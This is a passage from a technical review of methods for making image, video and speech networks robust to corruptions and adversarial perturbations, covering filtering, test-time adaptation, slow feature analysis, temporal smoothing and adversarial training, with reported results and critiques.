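The results also fit poorly with the reason given for the filter. Lee and colleagues argue that lighting, colour tone and background texture occupy the low spatial frequencies of a network's features, while object boundaries occupy the high ones. If so, the filter should help most against changes in brightness, fog and low contrast. On CIFAR-100, without re-estimation, it instead lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 52.1% under brightness changes, from 34.4% to 32.0% in fog and from 16.7% to 14.5% at low contrast, while raising it from 10.2% to 25.3% under Gaussian noise and from 16.8% to 50.9% under pixelation.

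The loss at low contrast makes sense, because lowering the contrast mostly changes the gain, which subtraction can't undo. Even with re-estimated statistics, the filtered network scored 45.1% at low contrast, while the standard one scored 55.0%. The 5.2-point loss under brightness is close to the filter's 4.4-point loss on clean images, which suggests that the filter did not help with brightness. Lee and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations when they motivate the filter, but they don't test any attacks.

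*Deep Frequency Filtering for Domain Generalization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lets the network learn its own filter, which seems to work the opposite way. A Fourier transform splits the channels into spatial frequencies, and a small module computes a mask for each image, with a value between 0 and 1 for every frequency. The network multiplies by the mask before transforming back. The masks displayed in the paper tend to pass low frequencies and suppress high ones. The paper also tests the method on finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. On a collection of pictures left out of training, average retrieval precision was 71.1% with the mask and 66.2% for the same architecture without it.

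The two findings may be compatible. An 11-by-11 average captures only broad variation, and the learned masks mainly weaken the finest detail, so a band-pass filter, like RASTA for speech, could work best. When Lee and colleagues kept only the local average, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images dropped to 39.7%. We can infer little from this about the masks of Lin and colleagues, because averaging over 121 positions discards far more detail than the masks do. Nobody has settled which spatial frequencies carry the nuisance, and the answer probably depends on the nuisance.

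### Measuring the statistics again

The network can also keep its features and replace the saved means and variances with ones computed from the images it processes in use. This needs no labels or retraining. In the haze example, the new mean is gμ + oW and the new standard deviation is gσ, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation recovers z exactly. Speech recognition uses the same mean and variance normalisation, computed over an utterance instead of a batch of images.

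A small batch gives a poor estimate, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the saved statistics (subscript s) with those of the current batch (subscript t):

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2 + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N sets how many images the saved statistics count for. With N = 16, a single new image has a weight of 6%, and a batch of 64 has a weight of 80%. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, re-estimation reduced the error score of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, from 76.7% to 62.2%. (The score divides the network's errors by those of an older network, so it isn't a plain error rate.)

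Kaku and colleagues found a similar gain on CIFAR-10. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics from batches that shared one corruption raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.6% to 81.9%, but lowered it on clean images from 94.2% to 91.5%. The clean images needed no correction, so replacing good statistics with noisier ones could only lower accuracy. Re-estimation also raised accuracy for stroke patients from 48.3% to 61.6%, but lowered it for surgeons from 67.2% to 65.5%. Normalising each example by its own statistics, in both training and use, raised accuracy for surgeons to 72.7%. The benefit of re-estimation therefore depends on what else varies within the batch.

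This becomes a serious problem on a video stream. Standard tests shuffle the images, so a batch contains many different objects under one shared corruption, and the objects average out. In 64 consecutive frames from a fixed camera, the content is as constant as the nuisance. Suppose a channel responds with 4 wherever a van is visible and with 0 elsewhere, and vans covered 1% of all positions in training. With the saved statistics, a van's normalised response is about 10. If a van parks in front of the camera and fills a quarter of every frame, the re-estimated mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the response drops to 1.7. Normalisation has removed most of the response to the van, for the same reason that the running baseline did.

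Collecting images over a longer period helps. *NOTE* (Gong et al., 2022) keeps a small memory of past images, balanced across the classes the network predicts, and adapts on samples from it, so a hundred near-identical frames of the van can't crowd out the other images. But the balance relies on the network's own predictions, which are least reliable just after conditions change, and a memory that covers a longer period also holds more images from the old conditions.

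### Adapting the weights, and starting again

Re-estimating the statistics leaves every learned weight as it was. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) goes a step further. It normalises with the current batch's statistics, then adjusts the scale γ and shift β that each normalisation layer applies afterwards. There are no labels to learn from, so it tries to make the network more certain. With $p_c$ for the probability that the network gives to class c, it measures uncertainty by the entropy

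$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

and after each batch takes a small step that lowers it, with η as the step size:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

A network's predictions tend to be less confident on corrupted images, where it also makes more mistakes, so lowering the entropy of those predictions often improves accuracy. It can also reinforce mistakes, because a confident wrong prediction has low entropy too. Even a network that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence has zero prediction entropy.

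Experiments by Lee and colleagues in 2025 show how little this step can add. In standard convolutional networks, Tent was more accurate than re-estimating the statistics alone by 0.8 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, but 2.3 points less accurate on ImageNet200. Most of the benefit in these networks evidently came from the statistics. In a vision transformer, which saves no batch statistics, Tent gained 3.2 points on ImageNet200 but lost an average of 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, where accuracy in fog fell from 27.6% to 22.8%.

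Tent's mistakes can also accumulate when conditions keep changing. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran networks through 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100 in a row without resetting them. Tent's error rate rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last and averaged 60.9%, compared with 46.4% for a network that never adapted. Re-estimating the statistics alone gave an average of 35.4%, and their method, CoTTA, gave 32.5%.

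CoTTA maintains two copies of the network. The student, with weights θ, learns to reproduce the predictions of the teacher, whose weights θ′ are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta' + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With m = 0.999, a single bad batch hardly moves the teacher. When an image looks unfamiliar, the teacher also averages its predictions over several altered copies of it. Finally, each of the student's weights has a small chance, such as 1%, of returning to its original value θ₀ at every step:

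$$\theta \leftarrow M \odot \theta_0 + (1-M)\odot\theta$$

M is a random pattern of ones and zeros, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. Like the 5% loss per frame in the running baseline, the restoration keeps old changes from piling up. After 100 steps, about 37% of the weights have never been restored.

A test with fifteen corruptions is short. For *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a much longer one, in which one corruption gradually gives way to the next over millions of images. All but one of the adaptation methods they tried ended up performing worse than a network that never adapted, even though some were designed to prevent such a collapse. They then tried a deliberately crude method, which adapts by a variant of entropy minimisation and reloads the original weights every 1,000 steps. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods on every benchmark they considered.

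This is strong evidence against long-term adaptation as researchers practised it in 2023. If the methods had accumulated useful knowledge over thousands of batches, erasing it at fixed intervals should have hurt performance. The reset interval is still a guess about how fast the nuisance changes. With batches of 64 and a camera at 30 frames a second, 1,000 steps take about 36 minutes, which suits fading daylight better than a car entering a tunnel. A reset also doesn't help if the images are misleading from the start, for example because an attacker chose them.

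### Units that respond less to what persists

Neurons in the visual system fire less when a stimulus continues or repeats. Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020), in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation in neurophysiology and perception*, gave this property to the units of an image network. Each unit has a suppression level s, which is a running average of its own past responses r, and subtracts a multiple of it from its current input d:

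$$s_t = \alpha\, s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = \max(0,\; d_t - \beta\, s_t)$$

In these equations, α sets the length of the memory and β the strength of the suppression. Each unit keeps a running baseline, but it averages its output instead of its input. Under a constant input, the response settles at d/(1+β) and never reaches zero. With β = 1, a parked van would keep half of its initial strength. The unit's output can't go negative when the van drives off, so the ghost is a temporary loss of sensitivity, and a second van arriving immediately would produce only half the normal response.

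The study's main aim was to explain biology. The suppression reproduced several effects recorded in neurons, as well as visual aftereffects like those people experience. In one experiment that bears directly on nuisances, networks had to recognise a hand-drawn doodle hidden in visual noise after first seeing a noise pattern without a doodle. Suppression trained on this task generalised better than a recurrent network, which carries information forward through learned connections between units. The preview made the task easy for a baseline method, since the units could adapt to the noise before any content appeared. Silence before speech gives RASTA the same advantage, but a camera rarely records the dirt on its lens without a scene behind it.

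Suppression has a practical advantage over re-estimating statistics because each unit needs only its own history, not a batch of varied images. But like all temporal high-pass filters, it also weakens useful signals that change slowly. Methods that smooth video features do the opposite, preserving slow signals and reducing fast changes.

### Teaching an image model with an event camera

An event camera applies the same principle in hardware. Each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness has changed by a set amount, usually on a logarithmic scale, so a steady scene in steady light produces almost no signals. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, asked whether an ordinary image network could learn something useful from such a sensor. They used a version of ImageNet that other researchers had made by displaying each photograph on a monitor and recording it with an event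 camera. Because the photographs are still, the brightness changes come from relative motion between the camera and the screen, which produces events at edges and none in uniform areas.

A network trained on these recordings serves as the teacher. The student is a ResNet-34 that sees the original photographs and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \alpha T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

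The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises differences between the student's class probabilities and the teacher's. A temperature of T = 3 makes both sets of probabilities less extreme before the comparison. With α = 0.2, the two terms have weights of 0.8 and 1.8, so the teacher has considerable influence even though it classifies only 48.4% of its own test recordings correctly.

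The teacher passes only its class probabilities to the student, not its internal features. The trained student takes a single still photograph as input and makes no comparisons over time. The experiment therefore tests what a network can learn from a sensor that records change, not a temporal filter. The figures below are in per cent, except the loss under noise, which is in percentage points.

| Test | Standard network | Taught by event camera |
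|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 73.9 | 69.7 |
| Greyscale images | 62.4 | 64.6 |
| Average over ten colour rotations | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Sketches of the same classes | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy lost under very fine-grained noise | 29.6 | 12.2 |
| Average of 19 other tasks, only the last layer retrained | 73.5 | 75.1 |

These gains come with a 4.2-point drop in the student's clean accuracy. Some of the gains don't require an event camera. Kihara and colleagues trained another teacher on edge maps computed from the ordinary photographs, and its student did about as well on rotated colours and sketches, but it lost 35.5 points under fine-grained noise, more than the standard network. Of the six methods they compared, only event-camera teaching improved all four of the following: performance on rotated colours, performance on sketches, resistance to fine-grained noise, and transfer to other tasks.

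Under pixelation, the student retains a larger share of its clean accuracy than the standard network when the blocks are small, but a smaller share when they are large. Kihara and colleagues attribute the reversal to the student's reliance on continuous contours, which large blocks break up. Strong contrast loss and elastic distortion hurt the student in a similar way, although it does better than the standard network in fog. It shows no gain under ordinary Gaussian noise, because the noise contaminates the broad and middle frequencies as well as the finest ones.

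A preference for edges doesn't by itself predict the effect of pixelation. The edge filter of Lee and colleagues raised a convolutional network's score on pixelated CIFAR-100 images by 34 points but lowered their vision transformer's score by 5.6 points.

Kihara and colleagues restricted their claims about adversarial perturbations to budgets of at most 1/255, one eighth of the 8/255 they used for adversarial training. They did not run stronger combinations of attacks. Even at these small budgets, event-camera teaching improved accuracy in only 19 of 30 combinations of architecture, attack and budget. Most of the failures were in the two largest networks, one of which lost up to 20.7 points.

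The student's adversarial gain also depended on how well the standard network had been trained. Kihara and colleagues retrained both networks for longer and with more varied alterations of the training images. Averaged over three attack budgets, accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack was then 16.7% for the standard network and 16.3% for the student. Under a one-step attack, it was 34.7% for the standard network and 28.7% for the student. The student's advantages on rotated colours and sketches shrank to about 2 points each.

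## The opposite case: keep what is slow and discard what is fast

When a van drives past a camera, the pixels it crosses change in every frame, from tyre to door to window, but the van stays in view for several seconds. Rain and sensor noise also change the pixels in every frame, but these changes carry no information about the van. On this view, a system that kept only what persists would retain the van's presence and discard the changes caused by rain and noise.

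The idea began as a theory of learning without labels. Wiskott (2003) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton described it in 1989 and that several groups built models on it from the early 1990s. They reasoned that a slow quantity calculated from fast-changing signals probably describes the object behind them. Robustness researchers added the claim that the unwanted part of the signal changes quickly. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, start from the observation that adversarial perturbations often lie at high frequencies. Dutson and colleagues argue that weather and sensor faults are often transient, and that the meaning of a scene changes more slowly than its pixels. The claim that useful content is slow can fail even where the claim that perturbations are fast holds, and vice versa.

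### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned the principle into a calculation. From an input x(t) with several components, the method looks for functions $g_i$ whose outputs $y_i(t) = g_i(x(t))$ change as little as possible. It measures change by the average squared rate of change over time:

$$\Delta(y_i) = \langle \dot y_i^2 \rangle_t$$

This measure has a useless minimum, because an output that never changes scores zero. Shrinking any output to a tenth of its size also cuts its score a hundredfold. Three constraints close these loopholes:

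$$\langle y_i \rangle_t = 0, \qquad \langle y_i^2 \rangle_t = 1, \qquad \langle y_i\,y_j \rangle_t = 0 \ \text{ for } i<j$$

A constant with a mean of zero is zero everywhere, so its average square can't be one. The last constraint stops the second output from copying the first.

Suppose two sensors give $x_1 = \sin t + \cos^2 10t$ and $x_2 = \cos 10t$. The slow content is $\sin t$, but neither sensor measures it cleanly. After rescaling to zero mean and unit variance, the first reading has Δ = 80.8, the second has Δ = 100, and no weighted sum of the two has Δ below 80.8. The method therefore first adds squares and products of the readings to its inputs. It can then form $x_1 - x_2^2$, which equals $\sin t$ and has Δ = 1 after rescaling.

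To find such a combination, a program rescales and decorrelates the expanded signals so that every direction has unit variance. It then computes the differences between successive time points and finds the direction in which they have the least variance. This is a standard eigenvalue problem, so the program finds the best solution within the chosen family of functions without trial and error.

The learned function acts on the current input or a very short window of it, so its output can jump as soon as the scene changes, whereas a running average lags behind.

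Wiskott and Sejnowski trained a network of such modules on simple one-dimensional objects. Depending on the training sequences, the same network learned to ignore position, size, rotation, contrast or, less well, illumination. It did worse when it had to learn to ignore several of these at once. The training sequences matter because Δ doesn't distinguish a slow object from a slow nuisance. The zero-mean constraint removes an offset that never changes, but a sensor that drifts throughout the training recording could produce the slowest feature.

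### A speech recogniser behind a slow filter

Pizarro and colleagues fed the output of slow feature analysis into a small speech recogniser. The recogniser's neural network has two hidden layers of 100 units and estimates which speech sound is present in each short window. A statistical model of pronunciation and word order then assembles the sounds into words. They trained the recogniser on TIDIGITS, a set of about 8,000 recordings of spoken digits.

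The defence pairs each sample of the raw waveform with the next, appends their squares and product, and keeps only the combination of these values that varies most slowly. A second version instead uses a low-pass filter that passes frequencies below 7 kHz and blocks those above 7.5 kHz. A third applies both steps. The team trained a separate recogniser for each version and repeated every experiment five times.

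The attacker wanted the recogniser to output a target string of one to five random digits. The attacker first worked out when each false digit should occur in the recording, then used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever it grows too large. The figures below are for a budget of 0.5 in the paper's units. The last column gives the error of the recogniser's output measured against the attacker's text, so a high error means the attack failed.

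| Processing before the recogniser | Word error on ordinary speech (%) | Word error against the attacker's text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.46 |
| Slow feature analysis | 2.28 | 43.50 |
| Slow feature analysis, trained on original and processed speech | 2.76 | 48.01 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80 | 44.32 |
| Both | 2.21 | 94.14 |

According to the abstract, the model is "more than four times more robust" at similar accuracy on clean speech. That figure is for the low-pass filter alone, which raised the error against the attacker's text from 10.46% to 44.32%, a factor of 4.2. The ratio makes the filter look more protective than it is, because a 44% error means that at least 55% of the attacker's words still came through, down from at least 89% without the filter. The combination blocked far more of the attacker's words but nearly tripled the errors on ordinary speech.

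Even when an attack fails, the transcript can be wrong. In the paper's example, a speaker says "five seven" and the attack turns it into "eight six five". With slow feature analysis or the low-pass filter, the recogniser outputs "five five".

The attacks were apparently not designed to get through the filter. Pizarro and colleagues also took the recognisers they had trained on processed speech and tested them with the processing switched off. All of them produced the attacker's text with an error of only 10 to 13%, so training on slow features had not made the networks themselves resistant. The protection appeared when the processing was switched back on. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the gradient calculation, but Pizarro and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

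It is also doubtful that the experiment tests the claim that words change slowly while attacks change quickly. At the usual 16,000 samples a second, two neighbouring samples are 0.06 milliseconds apart. Without the squares and the product, the slowest combination would be the sum of the two samples, a mild low-pass filter that passes 98% of a 1 kHz tone, 71% of a 4 kHz tone and nothing at 8 kHz. The "slow" part therefore still contains sound that oscillates thousands of times a second, whereas RASTA works on the much longer timescale of syllables. The experiment does support the narrower claim that this attack depended heavily on the top of the audio band, which a digit recogniser hardly needs.

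### Blurring still images

For a photograph, the same strategy means keeping what changes gradually across the image. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that ordinary attacks act mainly on fine detail. The evidence comes from CLIP, a network that classifies an image by matching it with written descriptions. In four versions of CLIP's image encoder, 89 to 95% of the energy in the attack's gradient lay at middle and high spatial frequencies. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did with 2/255.

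Blurring the input was a poor defence on its own. Under a strong gradient attack with a budget of 4/255, CLIP's accuracy fell to zero. A low-pass filter raised it to 30.8% on general image collections. On collections that require telling apart similar flowers, pets or cars, accuracy rose only to 8.2%, because the blur removes the detail that distinguishes the classes along with the attack.

Nie and colleagues therefore use the blurred copy only as a guide. Their program compares CLIP's internal descriptions of the image and the blurred copy. If the two are similar enough, it leaves the image alone. Otherwise it adjusts the image in three small steps to move its description towards that of the blurred copy and away from its original description. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 66.4% on the general collections and 60.3% on the fine-grained ones, while accuracy on clean images fell by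 at most 1.4 points.

One result suggests that these figures are too optimistic. On pictures of scenes, the defended system's accuracy was 39.8% without an attack and 43.8% under a 50-step attack. An attacker could always submit the unaltered image, so accuracy under the worst attack can't be above 39.8%, and the 50-step attack evidently wasn't the worst one. Nie and colleagues suggest that the perturbations contain clues about the correct class, which their method exploits. They also tried an attack that alters the colours of the whole image. This attack survives blurring and left the defended system with 3.7% accuracy.

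Daniali and Kim (2022), in *Perception Over Time*, attribute the robustness of human vision to its slowness. Recognition takes several hundred milliseconds and seems to proceed from coarse to fine. Their program turns one photograph into ten versions of increasing detail, which a network processes as a sequence. An attack lowered a standard network's accuracy from 78% to 15%, while the best sequence model scored 83.1% on the same attacked images. But the attack targeted only the standard network, and Daniali and Kim concede that their defence may prove vulnerable, as earlier defences did.

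In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reject smoothing because an attacker can adapt to a fixed filter. Their method shifts the image by a few pixels in various directions, computes the features of each copy, realigns the features to avoid most of the blur, and averages them. They compared this with plain smoothing of the features in a network that estimates distance using two cameras. At one attack strength, smoothing lowered the average error only from 63.97 to 63.86, while their method lowered it to 17.98.

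They also tested an attacker who knew every shift and calculated the perturbation through the whole procedure. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that had already been through adversarial training, the defence raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 48.2% to 56.1%. Against the informed attacker, accuracy was 53.6%, so about a third of the gain disappeared. This is a much better test than the speech defence received, but the method's designers say it is "*not* smoothing".

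### Smoothing a video network's features

Video has an actual time axis, so a network can combine a bad frame with its memory of better ones. But objects and cameras move, so averaging the same image position across frames mixes, for example, a van with the tarmac behind it.

In 2018, Jörg Wagner and colleagues addressed this with a modular filter for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The filter predicts the current features by shifting the previous ones according to the estimated motion, then corrects the prediction with the new frame. If a frame is missing, the filter can use the prediction instead. They tested the design on synthetic video.

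Dutson and colleagues wanted an add-on for almost any image network, and they began by defining what it should improve. Let f(x_t) be the network's output for frame t, δ the distance between two outputs and τ the number of frames. Stability is then

$$S = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} \delta\big(f(x_t),\,f(x_{t+1})\big)\Big]$$

Corruption robustness compares the output with the correct answer $y_t$ instead. With $c_t$ for the corruption that affects frame t, it is

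$$R_c = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \delta\big(f(c_t(x_t)),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

Both measures are averages over natural conditions, and Dutson and colleagues make no claim about worst-case attacks. A network that gives the same wrong answer for every frame has perfect stability, so training has to reward both measures. The add-on learns by minimising $-(R_c + \lambda S_c)$, where $S_c$ is the stability on corrupted frames and λ sets its weight.

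Two small cases show how λ can be set too high. Suppose the correct output is 0, then 1 for a single frame, then 0 again. Reporting the event adds 2λ to the loss for the two changes, and ignoring it adds 1 for the error, so ignoring it gives the lower loss if λ exceeds 1/2. Now suppose the correct output changes only once, after the first frame. Reporting the change adds λ, and repeating the first answer adds τ − 1. Dutson and colleagues prove that both limits hold in general. When λ is below 1/2, a perfect network can't lower its loss by smoothing away real events. When λ is above τ − 1, the best strategy is to repeat the first answer forever. When they trained a network on clips of eight frames with λ = 8, it repeated its first answer.

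The add-on replaces each feature with its running average, m(t) in the earlier notation, but lets the rate a vary. A small controller network compares the current frame and features with the previous ones and sets this rate separately for each feature. The result is close to the new value when a is near 1 and close to the old average when a is near 0. A more complex version can also use neighbouring positions in the previous frame, so a feature can follow a moving object. The original network's weights stay fixed.

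The variable rate is worth the added complexity. Dutson and colleagues first tried a fixed rate in a network that removes noise from video, which made the output less accurate and less steady. The network estimates the noise and subtracts it. Because the noise is new in every frame, smoothing the estimate across frames made it less accurate and left more noise in the picture.

The next table gives results for the learned add-on, which was trained separately for each corruption. Image quality is in decibels, and a gain of 10 dB means a tenfold drop in squared error. Depth error is a percentage of the true distance. Instability is the average change between successive outputs.

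| Corruption | Denoising quality, without → with | Depth error, without → with | Depth instability, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | 18.9 → 35.5 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 9.9 → 4.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 28.0 → 30.8 | 5.2 → 5.7 | 7.8 → 4.8 |
| Missing frames | 33.4 → 27.3 | 6.5 → 5.0 | 14.2 → 4.9 |
| Heavy compression | 29.0 → 32.2 | 5.7 → 6.5 | 7.3 → 4.9 |
| Isolated black and white pixels | 24.7 → 32.0 | 4.7 → 5.6 | 6.8 → 5.0 |

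The depth estimates became steadier under all five corruptions but less accurate under three of them. The clearest gains came when a patch or frame was missing and could be filled in from memory, although denoising got worse when whole frames were missing.

Some of the benefit also comes from training on the corruption, since the unmodified networks had not been trained on it. An experiment with artificial rain separates this effect from that of smoothing. The add-on raised image quality from 21.4 to 28.6 decibels. Retraining the network itself on rain, with no smoothing, gave 32.2, and doing both gave 32.6. Once the network had been retrained, smoothing added little quality but lowered the instability from 70.8 to 58.3.

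### Voting on traffic signs, and the cost of waiting

A car can also smooth its final classifications over time. In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) identify what a sign or light shows by a weighted vote over the last five to seven frames. Sharp, high-contrast and unobstructed frames count for more. The vote is the last stage of a defence that also simplifies the colours, softens the network's confidence and uses whichever of two cameras gives the more confident prediction.

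Without the defence, 37.4% of the perturbed inputs produced an error. The earlier stages reduced this to 23.6%, and voting reduced it further to 18.2%. Against attacks designed to defeat the defence, the error rate rose to 26.4%. The evidence is thin because the preprint describes its attacks only loosely and reports physical-world tests of just 15 perturbations.

The main objection to temporal smoothing is that it delays the response to real change. At 30 frames a second, Joshi and colleagues put the delay from their voting window at 167 to 233 milliseconds, and they name a changing traffic light as a problem case. They recommend a window longer than the typical disturbance, which lasts 2.8 seconds in their data, but their own window covers about 0.2 seconds. A raindrop that stays on the lens for 2.8 seconds will affect most of the frames in almost every window it appears in, so voting will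 rarely remove its effect.

Lengthening the window filters out longer disturbances but delays the car's response to real changes. If all frames count equally, a majority vote filters out a disturbance only if the window is more than twice as long as the disturbance. A real change must also fill more than half the window before it affects the result, so the delay is longer than the disturbance. With a window long enough to filter out a raindrop that blurs the image for 2.8 seconds, the car would take more than 2.8 seconds to register that a light had turned red, and at 50 km/h it would travel 39 metres in that time. Giving blurred frames less weight helps with raindrops, but not with a perturbation that leaves the image sharp.

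A running average has the same trade-off. With a = 0.05, it takes 14 frames to absorb half of a sudden change, such as the appearance of a parked van, but it reduces noise that is independent in each frame to 16% of its original size. With a = 0.5, it absorbs half of the change in one frame but leaves 58% of the noise.

The controller of Dutson and colleagues can avoid this trade-off only when it can distinguish a real change from a corruption. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van and a snowflake passing close to the lens both change many pixels at once. The smoothing fails if the controller lets the snowflake through, but if it suppresses the pedestrian, the car acts on earlier frames in which the road was empty.

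Memory can also preserve the system's own mistakes. Under extreme noise, the version that moves features between positions was about 6 decibels worse than the other methods. The gap appeared only on sequences of hundreds of frames, far longer than the training clips. Training on longer clips removed at least part of it.

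## The case for training against the worst perturbation

Both kinds of filter rely on an assumption about speed or frequency that an attacker can violate. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that perturbations confined to one band of spatial frequencies are effective against vision-language models, which answer questions about images. At a budget of 8/255, low-frequency attacks succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency attacks 82%.

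Adversarial training starts with a set of input changes that should not alter the answer, usually all changes up to a fixed size. It trains the model on the worst change in that set that an attack can find. The designer still has to assume that the set includes the changes the model will meet in use, and the usual set leaves out some of these, such as fog.

### One training step

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

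$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, and $S(x_i)$ is the norm ball of all images within ε of $x_i$. The inner maximum is the same worst-case loss that measures adversarial robustness, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to make that loss as small as possible.

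Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so Huang and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, the attack that Pizarro and colleagues used on speech:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the permitted range.

For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps. If brightening a pixel with a value of 120 would raise the loss, the program changes it to 122, and it adjusts every other pixel in the same step. After four steps in the same direction the pixel reaches 128, and the projection stops it from going higher. If changes elsewhere in the image later mean that darkening the pixel would raise the loss, the program darkens it, and moving from 128 to the lower limit of 112 takes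 eight steps. After the tenth step, the program treats the altered image as an ordinary training example with its original label and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It then computes the attack on the next batch against the new weights.

Training on random noise of the same size would accomplish much less than training on the worst perturbation. In a linear model with the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the worst perturbation moves every input value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the worst perturbation shifts the score about 55 times as far as random noise typically does, because the random changes mostly cancel.

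Huang and colleagues don't train on the attacked images alone. They use a loss called TRADES, which scores the network on the original image and adds a penalty if an attack can change its output:

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \kappa \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)$$

KL measures how far two sets of class probabilities differ. A larger κ buys more robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

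### Which corruptions improve and which get worse

Robustness to adversarial attacks might carry over to changes in lighting and weather. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested this on still images in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), so the frequencies they studied are spatial, not temporal. Their results are still relevant to slow nuisances because, as with the Deep Edge Filter, it makes no difference how long a pattern has been on the lens.

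Their main tool is a map of a network's sensitivity to each spatial frequency. They add a single wave pattern to an image X:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The pattern $U_{i,j}$ is a wave with a norm of 1 and the single frequency (i, j), r is randomly 1 or −1, and v sets the strength. With v = 4, the wave typically changes a CIFAR-10 pixel by an eighth of the brightness range. Yin and colleagues added each wave in turn to 1,000 test images and plotted the error rate at position (i, j), with the most gradual waves in the centre.

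The standard network was highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but narrowed the range of low frequencies that the network tolerated. When Yin and colleagues added strong random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

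Yin and colleagues then measured accuracy on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity. The table gives these accuracies as percentages. The third network has a spatial low-pass filter in front of it, and the fourth was trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations such as rotations and colour changes. They removed its brightness and contrast transformations because these are also in the test.

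| Images | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 81.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
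| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 86.0 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight corruptions, all of them noise, blur or digital artefacts, and lowered it on seven. Average accuracy over the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but a second score, which divides the errors on each corruption by the standard network's errors, got 8% worse. The second score worsened despite the higher average because the standard network makes so few errors on brightness that losing 8 points of accuracy there multiplies them by 2.6.

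Adversarial training hurts accuracy most clearly in fog. Part of every drop in the table comes from the 9 points by which it lowers clean accuracy. Compared with its own clean accuracy, the standard network loses 6.3 points in fog and the adversarially trained network loses 14.6. At low contrast, the standard network loses more, 14.0 points against 10.3, so these averages don't show that the adversarially trained network is especially weak to low contrast.

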